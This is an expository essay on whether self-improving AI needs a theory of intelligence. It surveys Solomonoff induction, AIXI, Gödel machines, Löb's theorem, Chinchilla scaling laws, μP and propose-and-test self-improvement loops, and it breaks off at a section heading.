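Suppose only two programs remain, a 10-bit program that prints 1 next and a 13-bit program that prints 0. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so the method gives 1 a probability of 8/9.

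The weights are a form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would say 10 comes next. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives these four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. We prefer 10 because 2k is a much simpler rule.

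*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out a guarantee for this method. A predictor's penalty for each symbol is −log₂ P, where P is the probability it gave to the symbol that came up. The penalty is zero if the predictor was certain and right, and one bit if it gave the symbol a 50 percent chance. If a computable predictor has a starting weight of 2^(−100) in a weighted mixture of all computable predictors, the mixture's total penalty will never be more than 100 bits above that predictor's. This holds for any sequence, even after a trillion predictions.

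No computer can carry this out. Some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can tell which ones, so the third step never ends. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that a computer can produce estimates that keep rising towards the correct value, but we never know how close they are.

A cleverer method wouldn't solve this problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it and, at each step, prints whichever symbol it gave the lower probability. The result is a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), no computable approximation matches the long-run behaviour of Solomonoff's method.

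Researchers still regularly use Solomonoff's theory to try to explain why modern neural networks learn so well. Sterkenburg criticizes the idea that the theory gives developers an ideal to aim for.

### From prediction to action

Hutter extended the theory from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, operates in cycles. In each one it takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a formula for the value of following a policy p, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions:

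*V(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)*

Here q is a program for a possible environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The rewards rₖ to rₘ are what the agent would collect in that environment by following policy p from the current cycle k to the last cycle m. The sum Σ covers every q that fits what has happened so far. AIXI finds the policy with the highest V(p) and takes that policy's next action.

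AIXI has no separate machinery for vision, language or planning. Its formula already favours any plan that would bring high reward in the environments that best explain the data. Hutter therefore argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

To make a claim like that precise, Legg and Hutter defined a measure of intelligence. They wanted it to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

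*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the score of an agent π. The sum covers all computable environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Environments with lower complexity count for more in the sum. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

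By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has low intelligence. It plays chess superbly, but chess carries little weight in the measure because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue fails in almost every other environment. Legg and Hutter point out that it would score lower than a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. This ranking seems right for a measure of general intelligence.

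*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. The measure is also hard to use in practice. Nobody can calculate a score exactly because K isn't computable, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test isn't straightforward. A designer therefore can't simply calculate which of two proposed systems has the higher Υ, let alone work out what change would raise it.

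AIXI is in effect a theory of how to learn from as little data as possible when computing time is unlimited. Hutter's own example is code-breaking. The widely used RSA cipher is secure because finding the prime factors of a very large number takes far too long. But the instruction "find the factors, then decode" is short, and AIXI ignores computing time, so the cipher is easy for it. An engineer building a real system can't ignore computing time.

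### The price of a computable version

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits, and allows each one at most t steps of computation per decision. It works as follows:

1. Before it does anything else, it writes out every possible string of a chosen length and checks which of them are valid proofs. It is looking for proofs that a particular program never overstates the reward it can expect.
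2. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and throws away those longer than l bits.
3. For each decision, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. Each one recommends an action and states the reward it can expect.
4. It takes the action that comes with the highest stated reward.

The proofs prevent AIXItl from selecting a bad program that overstates its expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXItl can justify at least as high an expected reward as any program that fits the length and time limits and has a short enough proof. This guarantee does not cover programs that perform well but lack such a proof.

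There are about 2^l programs to run, so each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits (125 bytes, or about two lines of text), 2^l is roughly 10^301. A computer running at 10^18 steps a second, about the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would have completed about 4 × 10^35 steps if it had started at the Big Bang. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were replaced by such a computer, the total would be about 4 × 10^115. A single decision would take more than 10^185 times as many steps, even with t set to one step.

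The setup takes even longer, because the time for checking proofs doubles with each extra bit of proof length, and the proofs are typically much longer than the programs. A program of 125 bytes probably wouldn't be very clever, and if the programs had to be as long as the 125 million bits that Nielsen allowed for the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's, 2^l would have about 38 million digits.

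AIXItl is a short program, which shows that a design can be both compact and general. But it has no efficient way to find the good programs among the bad ones. Hutter expected that removing the factor of 2^l without losing generality would be very hard. He disagreed in theory with researchers who think intelligence is too complicated for a few formulas, but he agreed that in practice one should supply special-purpose methods from the start.

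He even described how the whole approach might fail. Evolution did an enormous amount of computation and may have stored results in our genes that no quick method could recompute. In that case, he wrote, it would be impossible to derive an efficient algorithm from a simple formal definition of AI.

AIXI can still be useful to a designer who restricts it. Solomonoff's theory led to practical methods in statistics, such as choosing the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, and Hutter hoped that AIXI would lead to specialized models in the same way. But the designer has to choose the restrictions, with little guidance from AIXI.

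### Optimal according to which computer?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Solomonoff's and Hutter's formulas both assume a reference machine, a general-purpose computer that fixes how long each program is. The choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run. One machine can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant.

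Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that nothing similar holds for AIXI, though many people had hoped it would. They constructed reference machines that give a short program, and therefore a large weight, to one environment. This environment behaves just like the usual mixture of possibilities as long as the agent follows some chosen policy, but if the agent ever departs from that policy, all its rewards are zero from then on.

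Suppose the policy is "do nothing" and the nasty environment has 99 percent of the weight. If doing nothing has an expected reward of 0.05 (out of 1), then doing anything else has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, since there is only a 1 percent chance that the threat is empty. So AIXI does nothing. It also never discovers its mistake, because while it does nothing it sees the same evidence whether or not the threat is real. A predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

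Dependence on the choice of reference machine undermines most of the claims that AIXI is the best possible agent. AIXI gets the highest score on the Legg and Hutter measure only if the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can score almost as low as any agent can. Another choice of machine makes "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. Hutter had separately proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every policy, because for each one there is an environment that rewards it and penalizes the others.

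Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but we can't rule them out on that basis because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring the machine to imitate an ordinary computer with few extra bits wouldn't exclude them either. A machine that makes AIXI stick to a particular policy whenever the expected reward is above 0.001 needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine it came from.

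Another reply is that AIXI should explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an explanation at random, according to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This helps, but Leike and Hutter warn that an agent guaranteed to overcome a bad reference machine has to try things that it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, has a similar problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a choice of weights that prevents it from taking any action at all.

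The choice of machine is therefore a hidden assumption about the world. Machine learning researchers call the general problem "no free lunch". As Sterkenburg summarizes the theorems, every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. The exact results depend on what counts as success, and by weak enough standards some algorithms can succeed without such assumptions. So a theory of intelligence that a designer could use would have to be partly a theory of the world the system will operate in.

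### A machine that rewrites itself only when it has a proof

AIXI never improves itself, because its method is already ideal by definition. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a design much closer to the old picture of a program that rewrites its own code. The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine begins with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world by any ordinary method, which need not be very good. The other part searches for proofs. The program also contains a list of axioms, the statements from which every proof must start. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what resources each action uses, what the designer knows about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also include the program's own initial code and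 its goal, which might be to maximize expected reward over the rest of its life.

While the first part gets on with its job, the second does the following:

1. It tries out short programs that write proofs. They can add a line to a proof only if the line is an axiom, an observed fact about the machine's own memory, or something that follows from earlier lines.
2. These programs can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's software.
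3. The search looks for a proof of one specific kind of statement, that switching to the candidate at a certain moment would bring more expected reward than leaving the software alone and continuing to search.
4. When it finds such a proof, it checks that the moment hasn't passed, and then hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

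Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", provided the axioms are consistent. This means the machine won't make a small improvement when waiting for a better one would be worth more. The alternative to switching now is to continue searching, which includes every rewrite the search would find later. If waiting were worth more, the statement in step 3 would be false, and the machine couldn't prove it.

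Schmidhuber describes the machine as replacing slow tests with much faster proofs of how the tests would come out. A theory of intelligence would have to do this to shorten each generation of self-improvement. It's quite plausible for some changes. The machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of one of its own subroutines is worth the moment it takes to make the change, without calculating the expected reward of either option.

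But the theorem doesn't imply that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there can be useful changes that the machine will never make because it can't prove they are useful. A real machine would also miss any change it couldn't prove useful with the time and memory available.

Finding even a fairly short proof could take extremely long, because the search divides its time among proof-writing programs in proportion to their initial probabilities. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions, all equally likely, and the right program is 100 instructions long. Its probability is 10^(−100), so the search takes about 10^100 times as long as running the right program alone. Schmidhuber replies that the machine can improve its own search, and that this could remove enormous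 delays that AIXItl cannot avoid. That's true, but the machine has to find the first such improvement with the original search.

Optimality here also assumes that the axioms are true, and most valuable changes to an AI system depend on facts that nobody knows how to write as axioms. Researchers learned that the transformer beats the LSTM at predicting text by training both, but to prove this in advance, the machine would need axioms about the text that people write.

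Schmidhuber says we shouldn't worry about unprovable improvements, because humans can't do much without a proof either. This seems clearly wrong, because engineers constantly adopt changes that did well in tests but that they can't prove are useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, also tests its changes instead of proving them useful.

### Trusting a successor

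An agent that insists on proof has a further problem when it builds another agent like itself. The problem comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any formal system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves "if X is provable, then X" for a statement X, it also proves X (*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, 2020).

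Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that will act on its own proofs. The agent can't foresee every action the successor will consider, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, the agent has to prove "if X is provable, then X" for every X that might come up. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove every such X, including false statements like "2 + 2 = 5". So a consistent agent can't have this general assurance about its successor, or even about itself.

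Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the consequences in 2013, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes their set-up. Each agent in a line builds the next only after proving that doing so will achieve a certain goal. An agent can vouch for a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own, but that successor can vouch only for one with a still weaker system, and so on. Recursive self-improvement needs the reverse, and people who work on the problem call it the Löbian obstacle.

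There are partial remedies. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This is a reasonable precaution, but the protected parts can't improve. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two new logics that avoid this. These are useful because they let an agent reason about itself consistently, but they don't yet give it a way to find a better successor.

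Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for agents that demand proof. Companies use today's AI systems to help build new ones, although nobody has proved that these systems will behave well. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI had recently succeeded by moving away from logic and towards statistical learning. A developer who accepts strong evidence instead of proof can ignore the theorem, but gathering that evidence makes the checking stage of each generation longer.

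### Why a powerful predictor can't be simple

A theory less ambitious than AIXI or the Gödel machine might be usable by a computer and still be elegant and very general. Legg investigated this possibility for predictors of sequences of 0s and 1s in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He used a lenient standard, under which a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes and however much computing it needs.

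His argument starts from the same trick as Putnam's. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that always prints the opposite of what the predictor predicts. This program consists of the predictor plus a few fixed lines that flip its output, so it's only slightly longer than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor must therefore fail on some sequence that a program of little more than 500 bits can print. Predictors that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits do exist, but by this argument they must be at least about n bits long.

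Legg then proved that we can't verify very powerful predictors mathematically. Suppose we had a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence with a program of up to a million bits. We could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, and prints the predictor. This program would be short, because writing the number one million takes only about 20 bits. But we already know that producing such a predictor takes a program of about a million bits, so the proof can't exist.

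The same reasoning applies above some threshold, which Legg puts at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. For any level above it, some predictors can learn everything up to that level, but nobody can ever prove that a particular predictor can. Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

These theorems apply to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity, including sequences designed to defeat them. A simple method might still do well on the sequences people care about, and someone might be able to prove something useful about it. If the same limits do hold for AI in general, a theory would be less likely to replace experiments.

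These theories also don't give much support to Hanson's picture of intelligence as thousands of modules. Legg describes a predictor of close to the minimum length that has only two parts, a short search routine and a single enormous number. That number is the count of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. It accounts for nearly all of the predictor's complexity, but it isn't knowledge about faces, grammar or chemistry.

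The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor will eventually learn any sequence whose nth symbol can be computed within a limit of nearly 2^n steps. For the 300th symbol, that limit is about 10^90 steps. Sequences that take longer than this are practically impossible to compute, so it would be surprising if AI systems often needed to predict one.

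This short predictor isn't a working design either. After 100 symbols, it has to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. If we also require the predictor to be fast, Legg's flipping trick works again. The sequence formed by flipping each prediction takes hardly any longer to compute than the predictions themselves, so any fast predictor will fail on some sequence that is about as fast to generate.

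Every practical learner therefore has to give up on some patterns to learn others well. The theorems do not settle whether the patterns in our world have enough in common for a compact theory to cover them, and the world may well be much simpler than the worst case. Legg thought the sensible approach was to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and to study how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it ever does. He warned that this would be much harder to analyse.

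## Partial theories that already spare developers experiments

Legg expected the development of very general predictors to become mainly experimental, and AI development today largely is. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but they concede that people still train neural networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. The exceptions are a few rules that predict the results of certain experiments. These rules don't explain intelligence, but they are valuable because full-scale training runs are too expensive to repeat very often.

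Suppose a company wants to compare ten versions of a model, and training one at full size takes three months. If it can train a small model of each version at a thousandth of the cost and predict from the results which would perform best at full size, the comparison costs 1 percent as much as one full run. This shortens the testing stage of a generation, provided that results from small models hold for large ones.

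*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that AI companies often use much of their compute for experiments, which could hold up progress even if AI systems supplied plenty of ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, based on the limited data available, better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They think it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way, partly because developers can already extrapolate from very small models.

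### The Chinchilla formula

Most of that extrapolation relies on scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and compute increase. From the curve they calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Other developers built ever larger models, up to 530 billion parameters, and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

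This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of several sizes on each of nine compute budgets, giving the smaller models more text so that every run within a budget used the same compute. Each budget had a clear best size, because larger models were trained on too little text and smaller ones couldn't make full use of theirs. The best sizes followed a simple trend, which the team extended to the budget of Gopher, an existing DeepMind model. Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine.

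The team also fitted a formula to the results:

*L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

L is the loss, the model's average penalty per token, calculated like the penalty for Solomonoff's predictor but with natural logarithms (−ln P). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They give these predictions for Gopher and for Chinchilla, a smaller model that the team designed to use about the same compute:

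| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's data term is almost five times its size term, so the model was much too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, which adds 0.03 to the predicted loss, but its extra training text removes 0.09. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two changes together leave compute almost unchanged. The net drop of about 0.06 means that Chinchilla typically gives the correct token about 6 percent more probability than Gopher does.

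To check this, the team then trained Chinchilla. It beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts, and scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 percent on a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Forecasters had expected the best model in June 2023, more than a year later, to score 63.4 percent. Chinchilla also took much less computation to run because it was smaller.

A few hundred small runs had therefore replaced a search that nobody could have afforded at full size. But a wrong rule can be expensive. Kaplan's team had used one learning-rate schedule, designed for long training, for all its models. This made shorter runs perform worse than they could have and biased the conclusion towards larger models. Developers then spent two years training models that were too large. Gundlach and colleagues credit the corrected rule with a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency.

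### Correcting the constants

The new constants were also wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organization Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The published formula didn't fit them. It implied that a model of Chinchilla's size is best trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, the ratio that the original team's other two methods supported.

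One cause was that the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program had averaged errors where it should have added them, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. This second mistake also made the constants look far too precise. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that the stated precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

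Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Gopher's predicted loss becomes 2.00 and Chinchilla's 1.97, so Chinchilla's is still lower, but by less than half the original margin. The best size for Gopher's budget is about 70 billion parameters, the size chosen for Chinchilla. The practical advice therefore still holds, but some other conclusions would not. With the old constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss was 0.25 above the lowest possible value, and with the new ones it is 0.16 above. Anyone who had used the published formula to estimate the remaining room for improvement would have overestimated it by more than half.

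Developers still use laws of this kind, but they no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target for every model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model constantly may prefer a smaller one trained on far more text, since it will be cheaper to use. This would apply to an AI system meant to do research in thousands of copies. The best number of tokens per parameter is also lower when the text is of higher quality.

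Even the form of the equation is in doubt. *Skaling* (2026) fits the Chinchilla form and a new formula to the same runs and tests both on others. When fitted to a full set of runs, the two had similar errors on the most distant predictions, 2.5 for the Chinchilla form and 2.3 for the new one. When fitted to only part of the runs, their errors were 9.8 and 1.6. So the choice of formula can matter a great deal when a developer has few small runs and wants to extrapolate a long way, which is when a scaling law would save the most.

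A lower loss is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Chinchilla improved on Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The formula also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chan and colleagues note that much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from a different kind of training, in which models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed.

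### Settings that carry over from small models

Besides size and data, developers have to choose many other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. One of the most important is the learning rate, the η in the training rule given earlier. Training takes too long if η is too small and can break down if it is too large. The best value for a small model is normally wrong for a large one.

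We can see why by considering one artificial neuron that adds up weighted signals from n others. The weights start out random, with a typical size of about 1/√n, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the total stays about the same size however large n is. But training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up. With the most common training methods, each weight moves by roughly η at each step, which can shift the total by up to about n × η. If a developer doubles the number of neurons in each layer (the network's width) and keeps the same η, each step can shift the total by up to twice as much.

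For these weights, the remedy is to divide the learning rate by the width:

*η = η₀/n*

The developer finds the constant η₀ by experiment on a small model. If a network of width 256 trains best with η = 0.004, a network of width 8,192, which is 32 times wider, should use 0.004/32 = 0.000125. Other parts of the network need different powers of n. The full set of rules is called the maximal update parametrization, or μP.

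The rules came from a mathematical argument about infinitely wide networks, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu published in 2021. With most choices of powers, the signals in such a network either explode or never change. Yang and Hu showed that the remaining choices lead to only two kinds of behaviour. In one, the network learns to improve its outputs, but its internal features (the patterns its neurons respond to) stay as they were before training. In the other, the features also adapt to the data, which most tasks require. μP is the set of rules that produces this second kind of behaviour.

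Simon and colleagues reproduce a test of this on transformers of different widths. With standard rules, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider, but with μP it stayed nearly constant. A developer can therefore tune a narrow network and use the same settings on a wide one. A network 32 times narrower, with the same number of layers, has about a thousandth of the parameters. With the compute needed for one full run, the developer could try around a thousand combinations of settings on the narrow network, training on as much text each time as in the full run.

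Similar rules exist for the batch size, the number of training examples a network processes before each step. With the simplest training method, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps gives almost the same result. For the adaptive methods that developers use for language models, theory suggests multiplying the learning rate by √2 instead of 2. Training with larger batches can finish sooner on more chips, but it tends to use more compute in total, so developers have to weigh time against cost.

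μP works better than its theory can explain. The argument is about infinite width, and it doesn't show that the best settings should already be stable at the modest widths people use. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 which suggests that a few statistics of the network settle down quickly as width grows, and that these roughly determine the best settings. Adding more layers is harder to deal with. To keep the signals from exploding, a designer can shrink each layer's contribution in proportion to 1/depth or 1/√depth, where depth is the number of layers. Transformers learn qualitatively different solutions under the two rules, and it is not yet clear which matters more.

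Even so, μP is closer than the Chinchilla formula to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he described Fermi's reactor. Hoffmann and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to measure their constants, whereas Yang and Hu derived the powers of n in μP on paper. But a developer still has to find η₀ by experiment.

### Predicting results without understanding them

Scaling laws and μP are most useful for comparing versions of a known design. Many experiments instead test a new idea, for which there is no formula. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could learn from past research to predict the results of such experiments.

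A research team tested whether GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, could predict which of two competing ideas, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions, had won on more benchmarks. Both ideas in each pair came from the same conference paper. The model read descriptions of them without any results, and it could search for relevant papers. The team trained it on 6,000 older pairs and tested it on 1,585 newer ones, each with at least one idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff.

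The system got 77 percent right after this training, while GPT-4.1 and other leading models, which lacked it, did about as well as guessing. The team also asked 25 specialists in language technology to judge 45 pairs, with five people judging each one. The majority view was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, and the system on 64.4 percent.

The comparison with specialists is less decisive than it sounds, because those percentages represent only 22 and 29 pairs. Taking the single best specialist for each topic raises the human score to 27. The researchers chose these specialists after seeing the answers, which inflates the human score, but the remaining difference of two pairs is small.

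The most realistic test used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

For a team choosing between two ideas, such a predictor would save a useful amount of work, but much less than a good scaling law can. Suppose exactly one of the ideas works, and the team tries them one at a time until it finds the right one. If it chooses the first at random, it will need 1.5 attempts on average. A predictor that is right 64 percent of the time reduces this to 1.36, a saving of 9 percent, and one that is right 77 percent of the time reduces it to 1.23, a saving of 18 percent. The predictor could save more if a team had hundreds of ideas and could test only a few, though this would depend on how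 well it ranks the most promising ones.

The system does a small part of what a theory of intelligence would do, but nobody can extract a set of principles from it. Wen and colleagues call it a black box. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, using reasoning it had generated itself, its accuracy fell to about 48 percent.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. They had another model propose 289 superficial differences that might separate winning ideas from losing ones. The system's accuracy averaged 81 percent when a shortcut would have given the right answer and 69 percent when it would not. The system was therefore doing more than following any one of these shortcuts, but they acknowledge that it may still rely on misleading features.

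*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models with similar training can match or beat leading general-purpose models at this kind of forecasting. It covers only language tasks and does not show that the forecasts help researchers choose what to work on.

Both systems learned from the results of earlier research, so they may be best at judging variations on familiar ideas and worst at judging ideas as different from their predecessors as the transformer was from the LSTM. That would be a serious limitation, because those rare ideas are the ones developers would most like to recognize early.

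### Whether a scientific theory is coming

Simon and colleagues think these scattered rules are the beginning of a proper science, which they call "learning mechanics". It would predict broad quantities, such as how quickly a network learns and how well it performs, without explaining every parameter, just as a theory of gases doesn't follow every molecule. They are hopeful partly because researchers know the rule that changes the parameters and can record every number in the network as it changes.

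One of their examples starts from the basic training rule. Imagine that the error forms a smooth valley, and a parameter w is some distance from the bottom at w = 0. The slope at w is s × w, where s measures how sharply the valley curves. One training step gives

*new w = w − η × s × w = (1 − ηs) × w*

If η is 0.01 and s is 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w jumps across the valley but lands closer to the bottom. If s is 250, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w lands further from the bottom every time. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 200 here.

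When researchers train typical networks on all their data at once, the sharpest curvature rises to about this boundary, 2/η, and then hovers there while training continues. Theorists have since explained why it stops rising. Real valleys are not perfectly regular, so the jumps push the network towards flatter regions. Theorists can now closely predict the path of training in some realistic networks, although nobody has fully explained why the curvature rises in the first place.

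This is scientific progress, but sceptics can reasonably ask what use it is. Simon and colleagues discuss several objections, including that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They reply that large networks are a recent invention, that far more researchers are now working on the problem, and that major sciences usually take decades to develop.

Another objection is that the systems theorists understand are far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues accept this, but argue that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone understands the whole. μP is a good example. They also point out that technology has often come before theory. People built steam engines before thermodynamics was developed, and aeroplanes before much of aerodynamics was. Aerodynamics then helped engineers design better aircraft.

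The objection that matters most for recursive self-improvement is that we need a theory of data rather than of networks. Simon and colleagues say we need both. But a theory of data may be much harder to find, since it would have to describe what makes language, images and the rest of the world learnable. The mathematics of ideal agents led to the same difficulty, because no learner can do well without assumptions about its environment.

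The exponents in scaling laws are a good test of whether theory can replace experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that simple theoretical arguments suggest values of about ½ for both α, the exponent for parameters, and β, the exponent for data, but they measured 0.34 and 0.28. To halve the part of the loss that depends on model size, a developer would need four times as many parameters if α were ½, but nearly eight times as many if it is 0.34. Researchers suspect that the exponents come mainly from the structure of the data, but nobody can reliably calculate them in advance for realistic cases, so developers still have to run small experiments to measure them.

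Another reason for doubt is that progress so far hasn't needed a mature theory, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points out, so developers may have little reason to wait for one. A theory could still be possible, but it may not drive the next few generations of AI.

Simon and colleagues also consider whether AI will understand itself before we do. They think it more likely that people working with AI systems will make the important discoveries during a transitional period. The speed of self-improvement depends little on who finds the theory and more on when. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including how to predict scaling exponents, and expect that a theory could solve them within a decade. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If both estimates are roughly right, the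 first AI systems to run much of AI research will have to do it largely by trial and error.

### New designs

The rules developers have now help them much more with choosing the scale and settings of a known design than with finding a new one. Chinchilla had the same basic architecture as Gopher and differed mainly in its size and the amount of text it was trained on. μP likewise starts from an architecture that somebody has already chosen.

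Scaling laws can still help developers evaluate new designs once someone has proposed them. A developer can train small versions of a new design and an old one, fit a curve to each, and compare the performance the curves predict at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer and the LSTM. This works better than testing both designs at a single small size, where the one that is better at large scale may have little or no advantage. But the comparison is only as reliable as the extrapolation, and the developer has to measure a new curve for each substantially different design.

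Theory has contributed more directly to optimizers, the methods that decide how to change a network's parameters at each step. Simon and colleagues say that theoretical ideas motivated several recent optimizers, including Muon, which some developers use to train language models. But they list as an open problem why Muon and the older optimizer Adam consistently beat simpler methods at training language models. Theorists can suggest a promising optimizer, but developers still have to train models with it to find out whether it works well.

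## Self-improving systems that work by trial and test

Several groups have built systems that improve themselves by making a change and testing the result. These systems are the most direct evidence we have on tristanm's claim that self-modification requires a theory of intelligence.

### The propose-and-test loop

Most of them use some version of the same algorithm:

1. Start a collection with one program that works, even if it works badly, and choose a test that can score any version of it.
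2. Pick a program from the collection, usually one with a high score.
3. Ask a language model to change it.
4. Run the new version on the test.
5. Add the new version to the collection if it is useful, and go back to step 2.

This resembles evolution, except that evolution's mutations are random. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human code, so its changes are much more likely to work, but it still has to make many. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the model proposes hundreds or thousands of changes to a starting solution, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

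*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve balances high scores against variety in features such as program length when choosing which programs to keep. If it kept only the best program, the search could get stuck, because a mediocre program is sometimes one change away from an excellent one.

### A program that rewrites its own code

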